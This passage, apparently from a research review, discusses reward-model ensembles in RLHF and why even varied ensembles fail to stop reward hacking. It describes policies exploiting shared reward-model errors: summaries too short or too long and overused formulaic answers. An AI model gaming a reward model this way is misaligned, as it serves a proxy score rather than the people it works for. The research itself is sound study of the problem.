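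An ensemble drawn from different pretraining runs restrained policies better than one drawn from a single run, and both did better than a single reward model. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues were of the weaker kind because their members shared a pretrained network, as in most ensembles that take little compute to build. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. The worst-case rule, which depends most on at least one member disagreeing with the others, did worse in these experiments than the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

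Even the more varied ensembles didn't end reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In each case, all the ensemble members made similar errors, so the policy could exploit those errors without causing the members to disagree.

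Some of these habits may not come from errors in the reward model. If annotators tend to choose longer summaries, an honest reward model should score longer summaries higher, and with enough data all its copies will do so with confidence. An uncertainty penalty then won't discourage long summaries, because the models predict the annotators' choices correctly and with little uncertainty.
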